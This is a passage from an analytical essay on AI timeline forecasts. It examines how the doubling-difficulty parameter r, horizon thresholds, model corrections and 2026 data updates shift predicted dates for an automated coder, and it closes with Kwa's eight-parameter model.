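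When Lifland later allowed *r* to vary, the median moved by only about a month. The hidden uncertainty can still matter, because if some runs become faster and others slower, the earliest and latest dates move further apart while the effects on the median largely cancel.

A forecaster can also replace the three categories with one continuous distribution for *r*. A model by the forecaster Peter Wildeford, for example, lets doublings get easier or harder. We can compare the two approaches by giving *r* a bell curve with the same average (0.965) and spread (about 0.065) as Lifland's three values. With the first doubling time fixed at 4.5 months, the median time to reach a one-month horizon is 36.5 months, and the 80% range is 26 to 52 months.

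Moving ten percentage points of probability from *r* = 1 to *r* = 0.9 lowers the average *r* from 0.965 to 0.955. If the bell curve moves down by the same amount, its median date becomes 35.1 months. A small change of opinion now has only a small effect on the date, even without uncertainty about the doubling time.

The categories mean something different on the bell curve, however. The curve gives a 70% chance that *r* is below 1, compared with 45% in the three-way version, and no chance that *r* is exactly 1. Only about 11% of the probability lies between 0.99 and 1.01, where growth is nearly exponential. Two forecasters may therefore agree closely even if one reports a 70% probability of superexponential growth from a continuous distribution and the other reports 45% from three options. Comparing their forecasts would require the whole distribution of *r*.

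The three-way version still has one advantage. A forecaster may think that an *r* of exactly 1 is special, as the theoretical models of constant error reduction suggest. A mixture can express this by putting a large probability on 1 and spreading the rest continuously on either side.

The AI Futures Model keeps the AI 2027 formula but has a median estimate of 0.92 for *r*, which puts more than half of the probability on superexponential growth. Lifland rejected values such as 0.7 because they matched past horizons poorly when extended backwards and were more aggressive than other extrapolations. If the first doubling takes 0.48 OOMs of effective compute, an *r* of 0.7 gives an infinite horizon after 1.6 OOMs, compared with 6.0 OOMs for an *r* of 0.92.

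In December 2025, Lifland wrote that he should have given superexponential growth a probability of more than 45% in the original forecast. But the newer model's dates are later, mainly because it predicts that AI will speed up research less before coding is fully automated.

### Growth that becomes superexponential later

Lifland's first revision, dated May 2025 but made public in June, let a run start exponential and become superexponential later. According to titotal, about 25% of runs were superexponential from the start and 10% were subexponential. The other 65% began exponential and switched once they reached a randomly chosen horizon. One of the possible switching points was 0.045 working months, or about 7 hours.

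About 90% of runs therefore eventually became superexponential, twice the original share, yet the change made the median date later. A calculation with the AI 2027 values shows why. It assumes the first doubling after the switch still takes 4.5 months and each later doubling is 10% shorter than the one before.

| When doublings start getting easier | Months to one working month | Months to ten working years |
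|---|---|---|
| From the start | 28 | 37 |
| At a 7-hour horizon | 39 | 53 |
| Never | 42 | 73 |

A run that switches at 7 hours has by then taken 22 months to complete its first five or so doublings. It reaches a one-month horizon only three months sooner than a plain exponential, because few doublings remain over which the effect can build up. The switch makes more difference for a higher threshold.

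According to Lifland and Jurkovic, the full revision moved the median of the time-horizon method 18 months later, from August 2027 to February 2029. Better treatment of diminishing returns to research added 13 months, more than any other change. The delayed switch added 5 months to this median but made the median of the method that starts from RE-Bench about a month earlier. That method begins its extrapolation from a longer horizon, where the new probability of superexponential growth was higher than the old one.

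titotal found the delayed switch strange. If growth is still exponential today, the recent speed-up in METR's data can't be evidence for the curve, which leaves only the argument that longer tasks require fewer new skills. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that this argument is much stronger for long tasks than for short ones. A delayed switch does represent that belief better than an *r* of 0.9 from the start. It also requires more guesses, since the forecaster has to give a probability for every point at which the switch might happen.

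### Whether the weights were justified

titotal objected to giving roughly 40% of the probability to one particular curve that reaches infinity within a few years. The conceptual arguments seemed too weak for that, and a recent speed-up would support many other curves equally well. Even someone who was confident that growth would be faster than exponential would have little reason to choose this version.

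To test part of this objection, we can divide Lifland's 45% equally among three curves: the original one, titotal's quadratic curve, and an exponential that switches to a faster rate. With the dates calculated earlier for those curves, the mean moves from 38 months to 39 for a one-month horizon, and from 66 to 70 for a ten-year horizon. The choice of superexponential curve therefore has little effect on the average date, though it determines how early the fastest runs can be. Lifland also thought titotal's quadratic curve was less plausible than his own if growth was superexponential at all.

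Another critic, Peter Johnson, inspired most of the changes in the May 2025 revision. He argued that the forecast counted some evidence twice. It used METR's faster recent trend as a reason to expect superexponential growth, but it also assumed that AI was already speeding up research, which could explain the faster trend on its own. Lifland answered that superexponential growth and AI's speedup of research are separate processes and that a forecast should include both.

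Johnson is right that the same speed-up shouldn't count in full as evidence for both assumptions. But by the forecast's own numbers, research uplift explains only a small part of the speed-up. An uplift of 1.1 that applies to half of AI progress makes total progress about 5% faster, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to 6.7 months, whereas METR had measured 3.5 months. The rest of the speed-up could still come from something other than easier doublings, such as a one-time gain from reinforcement learning.

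Johnson also wanted the published forecast to show prominently how much the result depended on its two sources of acceleration. Lifland agreed that the possibility of superexponential growth deserved more prominence, and the revision includes tests with each source removed. Lifland said someone very confident in exponential growth who accepted his other assumptions would still get more than a 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

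### Explicit guesses and unstated ones

The larger disagreement is about whether to publish a model that depends on guessed parameters. titotal accepts rough models as an intellectual exercise, but objects to presenting them as rigorous research and to people basing life decisions on them. A model with many adjustable inputs can easily reproduce what its authors already believed. titotal advises making plans that would work under extreme uncertainty.

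The AI Futures Project replied that people have to make such decisions anyway. Lifland gives the example of someone considering law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over decades. A person who ignores AI forecasts because they are speculative is in effect assuming that very capable AI is a long way off. Preparing for "extreme uncertainty" doesn't avoid the problem, because an equal chance of such AI arriving in each of the next thousand years would call for different plans from a substantial chance in the next five. The project thinks that intuition combined with a model is better than intuition alone, and that publishing a model lets other people find its mistakes.

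Critics did find mistakes. The project calculated that fixes and improvements from titotal, Johnson and its own staff moved the original time-horizon median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. That outcome was still possible, but anyone relying on the first version would have been seriously misled about the odds.

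Every forecast gives weights to the shapes, even if it doesn't state them. A forecast that extends a single exponential without qualification gives that shape 100% and the others nothing. This is a good reason to state the weights, but it doesn't show that 45% is the right number, and readers still need to be able to tell measurements from guesses. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic added a disclaimer to their forecast saying that it relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

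One commenter on the debate proposed a compromise: giving a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Experience does little to correct intuitions about an unprecedented event, so there may be no good reason to choose 45% over 30% or 60%. With the wide spread in doubling times used above, raising the superexponential weight from 20% to 60% raises the chance that a one-month horizon arrives by month 30 from 29% to 41%. A range is less convenient than a single figure, but it better reflects how weakly the evidence constrains the weights.

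### Checking the weights against later data

Later measurements should shift the weights according to Bayes' rule. The forecaster multiplies each shape's weight by how probable the new measurement was under that shape, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

Suppose METR measures an 80% horizon of 38 hours at month 24, exactly what the AI 2027 curve with an *r* of 0.9 predicts. The exponential curve predicts 10 hours, and the subexponential curve predicts between 5 and 6. If measurements are typically wrong by a factor of two, and the first doubling time is known to be 4.5 months, the probability of superexponential growth rises from 45% to 86%.

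But the doubling time isn't known. An exponential with a doubling time of 3.3 months also reaches 38 hours at month 24, and 3.3 months is well inside the forecast's range. When the calculation includes the full range of doubling times, the superexponential weight doesn't rise and ends up at about 40%. One measurement shows how fast horizons have grown on average, but several measurements over a long period are needed to show whether the doubling time is changing.

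Later data can still rule out particular curves. To show how loosely the early data constrained forecasts, titotal drew six curves that a forecaster could defend with a plausible story, but did not endorse any of them. The table gives the dates at which they reach Jurkovic's threshold of a month and a half and Lifland's threshold of ten years.

| Curve | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
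|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter than the last | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential, with AI speeding up research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–2025 rate | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Quadratic logarithm | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-term exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| S-curve that levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

The first two curves have failed. They put the 80% horizon at about 250 hours by mid-2026, but the best 50% horizon that METR had measured by autumn was around 40 hours, and 80% horizons are several times shorter than 50% horizons. The second curve used Jurkovic's central values, so the original model's superexponential case failed. This doesn't refute an *r* of 0.9, because the curve also included the bug that exaggerated how much AI was speeding up research. Without any research speed-up, an *r* of 0.9 doesn't reach even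 a one-month horizon until July 2027.

A forecaster can compare a prediction about the horizon itself with these curves by converting it into a doubling time. Suppose the forecaster expects the best 80% horizon to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours in eight months. That is 1.2 doublings, or one every seven months, the same pace as METR's trend from 2019 to 2025. It is slower than even the AI 2027 model's subexponential curve, whose doubling time is 5.8 months at a horizon of 1.5 hours.

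A new system reaching 3 hours within two months would count against the prediction, but not conclusively. Horizons rise in steps as companies release new systems, and the usual measurement error of a factor of two is almost as large as the predicted increase.

The same measurement would provide much less evidence about *r*. Suppose it came 14 months after the AI 2027 forecast's starting point, by which time the horizon would have doubled 3.6 times. Leaving out help from AI research assistants, the central curves predict horizons for that date of 2.9 hours if *r* is 0.9, 2.2 hours if it is 1 and 1.8 hours if it is 1.1. The measurement would be closest to the superexponential curve's prediction, but all three predictions would be within the usual error.

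### Adjusting the model's answer

A simulation's output covers only the possibilities its authors included, so forecasters adjust it by judgement to get an all-things-considered forecast. In April 2025, Lifland's two methods gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder, and his own median was 2030. Both of Jurkovic's methods gave 2027, and he moved his forecast to 2028. FutureSearch's median, which Lifland and Jurkovic also reported, went from 2032 to 2033.

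These later medians are compatible with a scenario set in 2027. The distributions have a long tail of late dates, so the most likely single year comes before the median. In Lifland's original time-horizon simulation, the most likely year was 2026 and the median was August 2027. On AXRP, he said that everyone on the AI 2027 team had seen 2027 as one of the most likely years for AI to automate basically all human work, or close to the most likely.

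Lifland made a similar adjustment to the AI Futures Model's forecast in December 2025. With his settings, the model's median for the Automated Coder was late 2030, and its 90th percentile was 2062. He moved these to mid-2032 and 2085, mainly because he thought the model probably had undiscovered limitations and mistakes. He had made the same kind of adjustment to the older model, and by December the later date looked more accurate. He also thought that a shortage of training data might slow progress more than the model allowed.

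A rough calculation shows that doubts about the model can matter more than the weights on the shapes. In the mixture with a wide spread of doubling times, the median for a one-month horizon is 36 months. If the forecaster sees a 20% chance that the whole approach is wrong and the milestone won't come until much later, the median moves to month 44, when 62.5% of the simulated runs have reached the milestone (80% × 62.5% = 50%). Moving ten points between the exponential and superexponential shapes changed the median by less than two months.

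Kokotajlo treated the same model differently. His intuition was that the Automated Coder was no more than five years away, given how far AI had come in the previous five. He thought the model was more likely to be right than his intuition, so he mostly accepted its later dates but still gave his own view some weight. He didn't trust the model very much either, but he knew of no method he trusted more.

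## How far the dates move when a parameter changes

Kokotajlo and Lifland both adjusted the AI Futures Model's dates by judgement, but the dates they started from depended on their parameter settings. Sensitivity analysis measures that dependence. In the simplest version, a forecaster sets every parameter to its central value, changes one of them, records the new date, and restores the old value before changing the next. A parameter that moves the date by years deserves more research than one that moves it by a week or two, for which a rough guess is enough.

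This method misses interactions, where the effect of one parameter depends on the value of another. Suppose growth is exponential (*r* = 1), the threshold is one working month, and the other inputs are the AI 2027 starting values (a 15-minute horizon and a first doubling of 4.5 months). The wait is 42 months. Lowering *r* to 0.9 shortens it by 14 months, and raising the threshold to ten working years lengthens it by 31. Adding both effects to the original 42 months gives 59, but the actual wait when both change is 37 months, almost two years shorter. If *r* rises to 1.1 instead, the sum is 96 months, but the actual wait is 168, six years longer.

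Another approach is to change one parameter while drawing all the others at random, and to record the median date for each value. Kwa does this for his own, smaller model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. The result does not depend on one set of central values, but averaging can still hide interactions between parameters. For example, with Lifland's original weights on the three curve shapes, raising the threshold from one month to ten years delays the date by 28 months on average, but by 9 months in the superexponential case and 8.5 years in the subexponential case.

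To find interactions, a forecaster has to change parameters together. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, which form 528 pairs, so nobody is likely to check them all. The model's website has sliders for the five parameters its developers found most influential, and most published results for *r* come from people who moved those sliders.

A date from a slider can also differ from the median of the model's simulated dates, even when every parameter is set to its median. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the two dates separately because the difference can be significant. In the original AI 2027 model, the simulated median for a superhuman coder was August 2027. A single run with median parameters gave January 2027 if growth was superexponential and September 2028 if it was exponential.

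### Published results for *r*

The table collects the dates that people have reported for the Automated Coder at different values of *r*.

| Value of *r* | Automated Coder | Whose other settings | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range not stated | 2028 to 2049 | probably Lifland's | Kwa |
| 0.99 | January 2040 | probably Lifland's | participants in an online discussion |
| 1 | 2042 | probably Lifland's | a forum user |
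| 1 | 2034, later 2035 | Kokotajlo's | Kokotajlo |
| 1, with a 4-month doubling time | 2030 | Kokotajlo's | Kokotajlo |

"Probably Lifland's" is an inference from the website's history. According to the AI Futures Project, the site showed a forecast with Lifland's median parameters until after several newspapers had covered the model, and then switched to Kokotajlo's. Some of those newspapers reported Lifland's dates as Kokotajlo's, a mistake that a reader of the table could also make.

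Kwa later linked his 2049 date to an *r* of 1. The forum user's date for the same value was seven years earlier. Neither listed their other settings, so the cause of the gap is unclear. Kokotajlo replied to Kwa that the website also accepts values above 1, so a user can push the date as far into the future as they like. The 21-year range therefore depends partly on which values of *r* Kwa considered plausible.

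Kwa has also argued that the late end of his range may already conflict with the evidence. The model's median estimate was that AI made coding 1.6 times faster at the start of 2026. Under his simplifying assumptions, this means AI had automated 37.5% of the work. If the share a year earlier was at most 20%, the log-odds of automation rose by at least 0.88 in a year. At that pace, the share reaches 99% by late 2031. Both shares are guesses, so this doesn't rule out the 2040s, but a date that late would require automation to slow considerably.

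### Why Lifland's date moves more than Kokotajlo's

Setting *r* to 1 delays the Automated Coder by about five years with Kokotajlo's settings. With Lifland's, it moves the model's median from late 2030 to 2042, a delay of more than eleven years. Much of the difference comes from the thresholds. In December 2025 Kokotajlo thought an Automated Coder would have an 80% horizon of about three working years, while the threshold associated with Lifland's settings was about 125 years.

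The shape formula gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose the best 80% horizon at the start was 42 minutes, METR's estimate for what was probably Claude Opus 4.5. Kokotajlo's threshold is then 13.1 doublings away and Lifland's is 18.4. The next table gives the effective compute needed to reach each threshold, as a multiple of the amount needed for the first doubling. It uses the model's median *r* of 0.92 for both forecasters.

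| Threshold | *r* of 0.92 | *r* of 1 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 working years | 8.3 | 13.1 | 57% |
| 125 working years | 9.8 | 18.4 | 88% |

Reaching the much higher threshold takes only 18% more effective compute than reaching the lower one when *r* is 0.92, but 41% more with exponential growth. Switching to exponential growth therefore makes a bigger difference for someone with a high threshold.

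This still doesn't account for the whole delay. Lifland's requirement rises by 88%, but the wait from December 2025 more than triples, from 5 years to 16. The rest of the delay comes from the conversion to calendar time. In the model, growth in compute and research staff slows down, so an OOM of effective compute takes longer to add in the late 2030s than in the late 2020s. A later Automated Coder also means AI gives researchers less help in the meantime.

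The slowdown can widen the uncertainty in the forecast date. If the milestone moves into a period of slow growth, the same uncertainty about the effective compute required covers more years. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog asked whether another year of data should narrow the forecast, and the reply was that it should on average, but that evidence of slower progress might widen it.

### Different settings with the same result

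Participants in the online discussion raised *r* to 0.99, which moved the date of the Automated Coder to January 2040. Raising the present doubling time to 9.5 months, with *r* unchanged, moved it to December 2039. They also tried the highest threshold the website allowed, and tracked the date of superintelligence, which in the model means AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

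| Change to the starting settings | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* of 0.99 | January 2040 | March 2044 | 4 years 2 months |
| Present doubling time of 9.5 months | December 2039 | February 2044 | 4 years 2 months |
| Highest threshold, *r* of 0.95 | July 2038 | August 2042 | 4 years 1 month |
| Highest threshold, *r* of 0.95, doubling time of 6 months | August 2040 | November 2044 | 4 years 3 months |

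These combinations are interchangeable because the model uses *r*, the doubling time and the threshold only to calculate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs.

The formula closely reproduces the match between an *r* of 0.99 and a doubling time of 9.5 months. Lifland's threshold is 18.4 doublings away, so raising *r* from 0.92 to 0.99 increases the total time from 9.8 to 16.9 times the length of the first doubling, a factor of 1.72. Multiplying his median doubling time of 5.5 months by that factor gives 9.5 months.

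A forecaster who thinks doublings are slow but getting easier can therefore get the same date as one who thinks they are fast but all equally hard.

The time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence is about four years in every row of the table, however the user delayed the Automated Coder. One participant had noticed that this gap was 2.7 years with an *r* of 0.90 and more than four years with an *r* of 1, which seemed to suggest that *r* also controlled the later stages. Since other ways of delaying the Automated Coder produce a similar gap, the extra time seems to come from the delay rather than from *r* itself, probably again because compute grows more slowly in later years. A smaller effect may come from the automation curve, which rises more gradually when full automation needs more effective compute.

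### The threshold matters most when doublings get harder

Forecasters' milestone thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand. The next table shows how long it takes to reach each threshold with the AI 2027 starting values and no help from AI research assistants. Jurkovic's threshold and Lifland's earlier one were for a superhuman coder, while the others were for an Automated Coder, which is a somewhat different milestone.

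| 80% horizon required | Chosen by | *r* of 0.9 | *r* of 1 | *r* of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working month (167 hours) | METR's extrapolation, at 50% reliability | 28 months | 42 months | 65 months |
| 1.5 months (250 hours) | Jurkovic, 2025 | 29 months | 45 months | 71 months |
| 1 year (2,000 hours) | Kokotajlo, April 2026 | 34 months | 58 months | 110 months |
| 3 years (6,000 hours) | Kokotajlo, December 2025 | 35 months | 65 months | 135 months |
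| 10 years (20,000 hours) | Lifland, 2025 | 37 months | 73 months | 168 months |
| 125 years (250,000 hours) | Lifland's settings in the AI Futures Model | 39 months | 90 months | 256 months |

Raising the threshold from Jurkovic's value to 125 years delays the forecast date by 10 months when *r* is 0.9, almost four years when it is 1, and more than 15 years when it is 1.1. At 0.9, even an infinite threshold would add only another five or six months.

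The effect of a small disagreement about the threshold varies just as much. If one person sets it at ten years and another at twenty, their thresholds are one doubling apart. That doubling takes about 24 days if *r* is 0.9, four and a half months if it is 1, and about 21 months if it is 1.1.

More evidence about METR's tasks might not settle the threshold. METR points out that all its tasks are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months involves other people. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to do a person's three-year project alone, or it might need the usual feedback from a manager. METR has no tasks in which the AI exchanges several messages with a person, so its definition leaves unclear which of these a three-year horizon means. The difference matters a great deal for replacing a company's coders.

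Kokotajlo's 2034 result shows how the model responds when *r* changes but his three-year requirement doesn't, and he wasn't sure that the requirement should stay the same. If he came to believe that growth was exponential, he would probably reconsider it and forecast a date earlier than 2034. In the table, raising *r* from 0.9 to 1 adds 30 months if the requirement stays at three years, 23 months if it drops to one year, and 10 months if it drops to 1.5 months.

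### Why *r* mattered less in the AI 2027 model

The original AI 2027 model gives a date of January 2027 with superexponential growth and September 2028 with exponential growth, a difference of 20 months. The same kind of change in the growth curve moves the newer model's date by five years or more.

Part of the reason is that, in the old model, AI greatly sped up research before it could fully automate coding. At Lifland's ten-year threshold, the waits in the table are 37 months for an *r* of 0.9 and 73 months for an *r* of 1, a gap of 36 months. The old model's research speed-up cut any such wait to about 53% of its length, which gives 19 and 38 months. The gap is then 19 months, close to the published 20.

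The AI Futures Model has less of this early acceleration, and its compute and staff grow more slowly in later years. Both changes increase the effect of *r*. A sensitivity test on the old model would have shown that the curve's shape mattered, but would have greatly understated how much it matters under the newer assumptions.

### Changes to the equations

A sensitivity analysis can only vary quantities that the modeller has included. The original AI 2027 model had no parameter for diminishing returns to software research, so varying its parameters could not show how that omission affected the date. The corrections to the time-horizon method, with Lifland's settings, show how far such choices can move the date.

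| Correction | Effect on the median |
|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to software research | 13 months later |
| Growth that can become superexponential after the start | 5 months later |
| Fixed interpolation of the research speed-up | 9 months later |

The first two effects come from Lifland and Jurkovic's May 2025 revision, and the third from the bug that titotal's critique exposed. Together they moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. In the *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project calls revisions of this size normal for a new field. They may be, but this 27-month shift came almost entirely from changes in how the model calculated its dates. The model's published range couldn't have accounted for the shift, because every simulated run used the same equations.

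The AI Futures Model changed more. With median parameters and superexponential growth in both models, the forecast date for the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. Its developers divided the five-year difference roughly as follows.

| Source of the difference | Delay | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| New estimates, mostly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year | parameters |
| Less research speed-up before coding is fully automated | 2 years | equations |
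| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year | inputs |
| Experiments that need compute as well as labour | 1 year | equations |

Only a small part of this came from watching AI progress. About 0.6 years of the first row comes from 80% horizons growing more slowly than the forecasters had expected. They noted that this left out Claude Opus 4.5's better result at 50% reliability. The two years in the second row come from both diminishing returns and lower estimates of how much AI helps before it can fully automate coding. Half of the difference in those estimates comes from the interpolation bug, and the other half from the old method, which was more optimistic than the new one.

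A breakdown like this is inexact because the parameters interact, so the share assigned to each change depends on which is made first. In the simple calculation, moving from an *r* of 0.9 and a one-month threshold to an *r* of 1 and a ten-year threshold adds 45 months. If *r* changes first, it accounts for 14 months and the threshold for 31. If the threshold changes first, it accounts for 9 months and *r* for 36. The developers' four figures are therefore best read as a rough guide to what mattered.

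The gap also depends on which of the old model's dates one measures from. It is three and a quarter years from the exponential date of September 2028. The developers used the superexponential date because the newer model's median settings are also superexponential.

The old model gave a 50% chance of a superhuman coder before its median date, and the new model gives a 9% chance of one before that same date. The same people built both models within a year, with many of the same beliefs about AI, so the difference is perhaps the clearest sign of the uncertainty that a simulation leaves out.

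### Davidson's model and GATE

New input data can move a date just as far, even if the equations stay the same. Davidson's takeoff model, which calculates how AI speeds up the research that improves it, gave a median of around 2040 with his 2023 settings. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected. With updated inputs, the model's median falls to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* gives the updated median as around 2030.

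The date moves about ten years earlier, from 2040 to 2030, in the opposite direction to the corrections to the AI 2027 model. Counted from 2023, the time to the milestone falls from 17 years to 7. If the requirement stayed fixed and only the growth of effective compute changed, effective compute would have to grow by 2.4 times as many orders of magnitude a year to reach the milestone in 2030. The real change in growth was probably smaller, because AI in the model also starts to speed up research sooner.

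People could test Davidson's model from the start. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents a website with adjustable parameters and a summary of 10,000 simulated runs. A second set of runs uses more aggressive estimates of the compute needed to automate all productive tasks. The site also ranks the parameters by importance, based on an analysis that Epoch AI calls superficial. Even a thorough sensitivity analysis would only have shown how much an error in each input would matter. Discovering that the central estimates of growth were too low required new measurements.

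GATE, a later model from Epoch AI, also represents how AI affects the wider economy and how the economy affects investment in AI. With its median parameters, it predicts human-level AI in 2034. Both models estimate the effective compute required by comparison with the human brain, so neither has a time-horizon threshold or a doubling difficulty growth factor. Their hard-to-measure input is instead the number of OOMs between today's systems and AI that can do everything.

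An input to a forecast of human-level AI can be wrong by many OOMs without anyone noticing for some time. The *Response* cites a forecast by Ted Sanders, a forecaster at OpenAI. Kokotajlo found that the forecast's median estimate of the compute needed to run transformative AI was 8 to 10 OOMs above the compute needed to run GPT-4, which he thought was far too high.

### The forecast updates of 2026

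After the model changes of 2025, new data on AI moved the AI Futures Project's dates in the opposite direction. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from April, gives these medians for the Automated Coder:

| Forecaster | Before | April 2026 | Present doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 | 5.5 months, lowered to 4 |
| Lifland | early 2032 | mid-2030 | 5.5 months, lowered to 4.5 |

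The dates in the "before" column are a few months earlier than those in the December announcement, which gave 2030 for Kokotajlo and mid-2032 for Lifland.

Both forecasters shortened the doubling time for similar reasons. METR's enlarged task suite showed a faster trend than the old suite, and new systems such as Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 continued the fast growth since 2024. Kokotajlo also lowered his threshold from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. As further evidence of fast progress, the update cites Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which had annualized revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

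The doubling time probably accounts for most of Kokotajlo's change. At the start of 2026, late 2029 was about 46 months away. Shortening the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 reduces that to 33 months, or autumn 2028. Lowering the threshold from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, and if *r* is 0.92, those last doublings take only about a month and a half each. That moves the date another two or three months earlier, close to mid-2028. If growth were exponential, the lower threshold alone would have moved it more than six months.

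Lifland's revision of the doubling time from 5.5 to 4.5 months reduces the effective compute required by the same amount as lowering his *r* from 0.92 to 0.89. Forecasters can check the doubling time against recent measurements, but such a small change in *r* would be much harder to detect.

Lifland's AGI forecasts show both kinds of revision. The group here defines AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

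| Date of forecast | Lifland's median for AGI | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2032 | early results from the AI 2027 model |
| April 2025 | 2031 | the finished AI 2027 model |
| July 2025 | 2033 | corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools can slow programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | early results from the AI Futures Model |
| April 2026 | about mid-2033 | faster growth in time horizons |

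The medians to November 2025 come from the AI Futures Project's forecast history, and the last one applies the shift of about a year and a half reported in the April update. Between April and November 2025, Lifland's median moved later by four years, largely because of work on the models. Over the next few months, it moved earlier by about a year and a half, mostly because of new measurements.

Kokotajlo's median for the same milestone went from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026. Several newspapers exaggerated this change by comparing 2027, which had been the group's most likely single year, with a median from the new model. The median would have come after the most likely year even if nobody had changed their mind.

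The AI Futures Project's next update, in August 2026, moved the dates only slightly earlier. People disagreed strongly about *r* and the threshold, so the group added two other ways to estimate the effective compute required, one from coding uplift and one from AI companies' revenue, and combined all three with weights. The three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found this somewhat reassuring because he had chosen the parameters without working out the results.

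A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog quoted a median of October 2027 for Kokotajlo's version based on uplift, with a 10th percentile of November 2026 and a 90th percentile of May 2031. Another page gave November 2027 for the same milestone, and the two pages differed by five months on a later milestone, an AI that can take over all AI research. The dates probably differ because one page reports a single run with median parameters and the other reports the median of many runs.

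Brendan Halstead, who published his own forecast for the first time in August, thought the model was too confident. It gave about a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and almost 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80%, partly because AI systems might become technically capable before they were reliable enough to replace human coders.

The August update also corrected a calibration error similar to mixing figures from different estimates of software growth. To convert METR's trend into effective compute, the model had used the rate at which effective compute would have grown without AI assistance. If AI was already speeding up research, the true rate was higher, and the model underestimated the effective compute needed for each doubling. Suppose the horizon doubles three times a year and effective compute grows by 1.6 OOMs a year with AI's help, but by 1.43 without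 it. The old method gives 0.48 OOMs per doubling and the corrected one gives 0.53. At 1.6 OOMs a year, ten doublings take 3.0 years by the old method and 3.3 by the corrected one, so the error would have made the forecast about four months too early.

As a separate check, the group compares real events with the *AI 2027* scenario, in which full coding automation arrives at the start of 2027. In April it estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August at 70–90%. At 75%, the 21 months from April 2025 become 28, which puts the Automated Coder in mid-2027. At 60%, they become 35, which moves the date to early 2028. Part of the apparent speed-up between April and August may have come from the group dropping some older predictions from the comparison.

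The August forecasts also have a narrower meaning than the earlier ones. Before August, some of the forecasters assumed that only technical difficulty would slow AI down, although the model's documentation implied that their forecasts allowed for other delays. From August, all their dates are conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible. If a government restricts AI development, for example, the Automated Coder could arrive years after the forecast date even if the forecasters chose the right *r* and the right threshold.

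## Models that do without the shape parameter

Forecasters who can't agree on *r* can build a model without it. Kwa did this in the METR research note that criticised the AI Futures Model for its sensitivity to *r*. His model keeps effective compute but drops the time horizon, and therefore the horizon threshold. It has 8 parameters instead of 33, and he built it and wrote it up in about 15 hours. The AI Futures Project took a similar step in August 2026, when it added forecasts based on coding uplift and revenue.

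### Kwa's eight-parameter model

The model is a loop. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of AI research, which frees human researchers to concentrate on the rest. Research then goes faster, software improves, and effective compute rises further. Two equations describe this:

*f* = σ(*v* × (ln(*C* × *S*) − ln *E*₅₀))

d*S*/d*t* = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^*α* × *C*^*ζ* × *S*^(1 − *β*)

The upper equation gives *f*, the share of research tasks that AI can do. Effective compute is again the product of compute (*C*) and software efficiency (*S*). *E*₅₀ is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and *v* sets how quickly the share rises from there. The function σ is the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), which METR also fits to success rates.

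The lower equation gives the speed at which software improves. *L* is the number of human researchers, who work only on the tasks that AI can't do. If AI does 75% of the tasks, each remaining task gets four times as many people, which Kwa counts as an uplift of 4. AI's own share of the work never causes delays, because he assumes that AI does it much faster than people would.

The exponents *α* and *ζ* set how much research output rises with labour and with compute, which the model combines in a Cobb–Douglas function. As in the AI Futures Model, *β* sets how much harder it becomes to improve software as the software gets better.

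| Input | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Software growth in January 2026 | 5x a year |
| 1/*v* | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Share of tasks that AI could do in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Labour's share of the exponents, *α* / (*α* + *ζ*) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| *α* + *ζ* | 0.8 to 1 |
| *β* | 0.3 to 1 |
| Research staff | doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Compute | 2.6x a year until 2029, then slowing from 2x in 2030 to 1.25x in 2058 |

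Kwa took these values from other models and from asking people, and he calls them educated guesses. The simulation draws each uncertain input independently from its range.

### How much effective compute automation takes

The upper equation is easier to interpret in terms of odds. If *E* is effective compute, rearranging gives

ln(*f* / (1 − *f*)) = *v* × ln(*E* / *E*₅₀).

At *E*₅₀ the share is 50% and both sides of the equation are zero. Multiplying effective compute by e^(1/*v*) raises the right side to 1, which makes the odds 2.72 to 1 and the share 73%. Kwa's range for 1/*v* is 1.5 to 4.2, so this step takes between 4.5 (e^1.5) and 67 (e^4.2) times as much effective compute.

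The difference compounds as the share rises to 99%, where the odds are 99 to 1. In the table, the share starts at 37.5%, the middle of Kwa's range, and effective compute grows 13x a year (5 × 2.6) throughout.

| 1/*v* | Effective compute to go from 50% to 73% | OOMs to go from 37.5% to 99% | Years at 13x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.5x | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| 2.85 | 17x | 6.3 | 5.7 |
| 4.2 | 67x | 9.3 | 8.4 |

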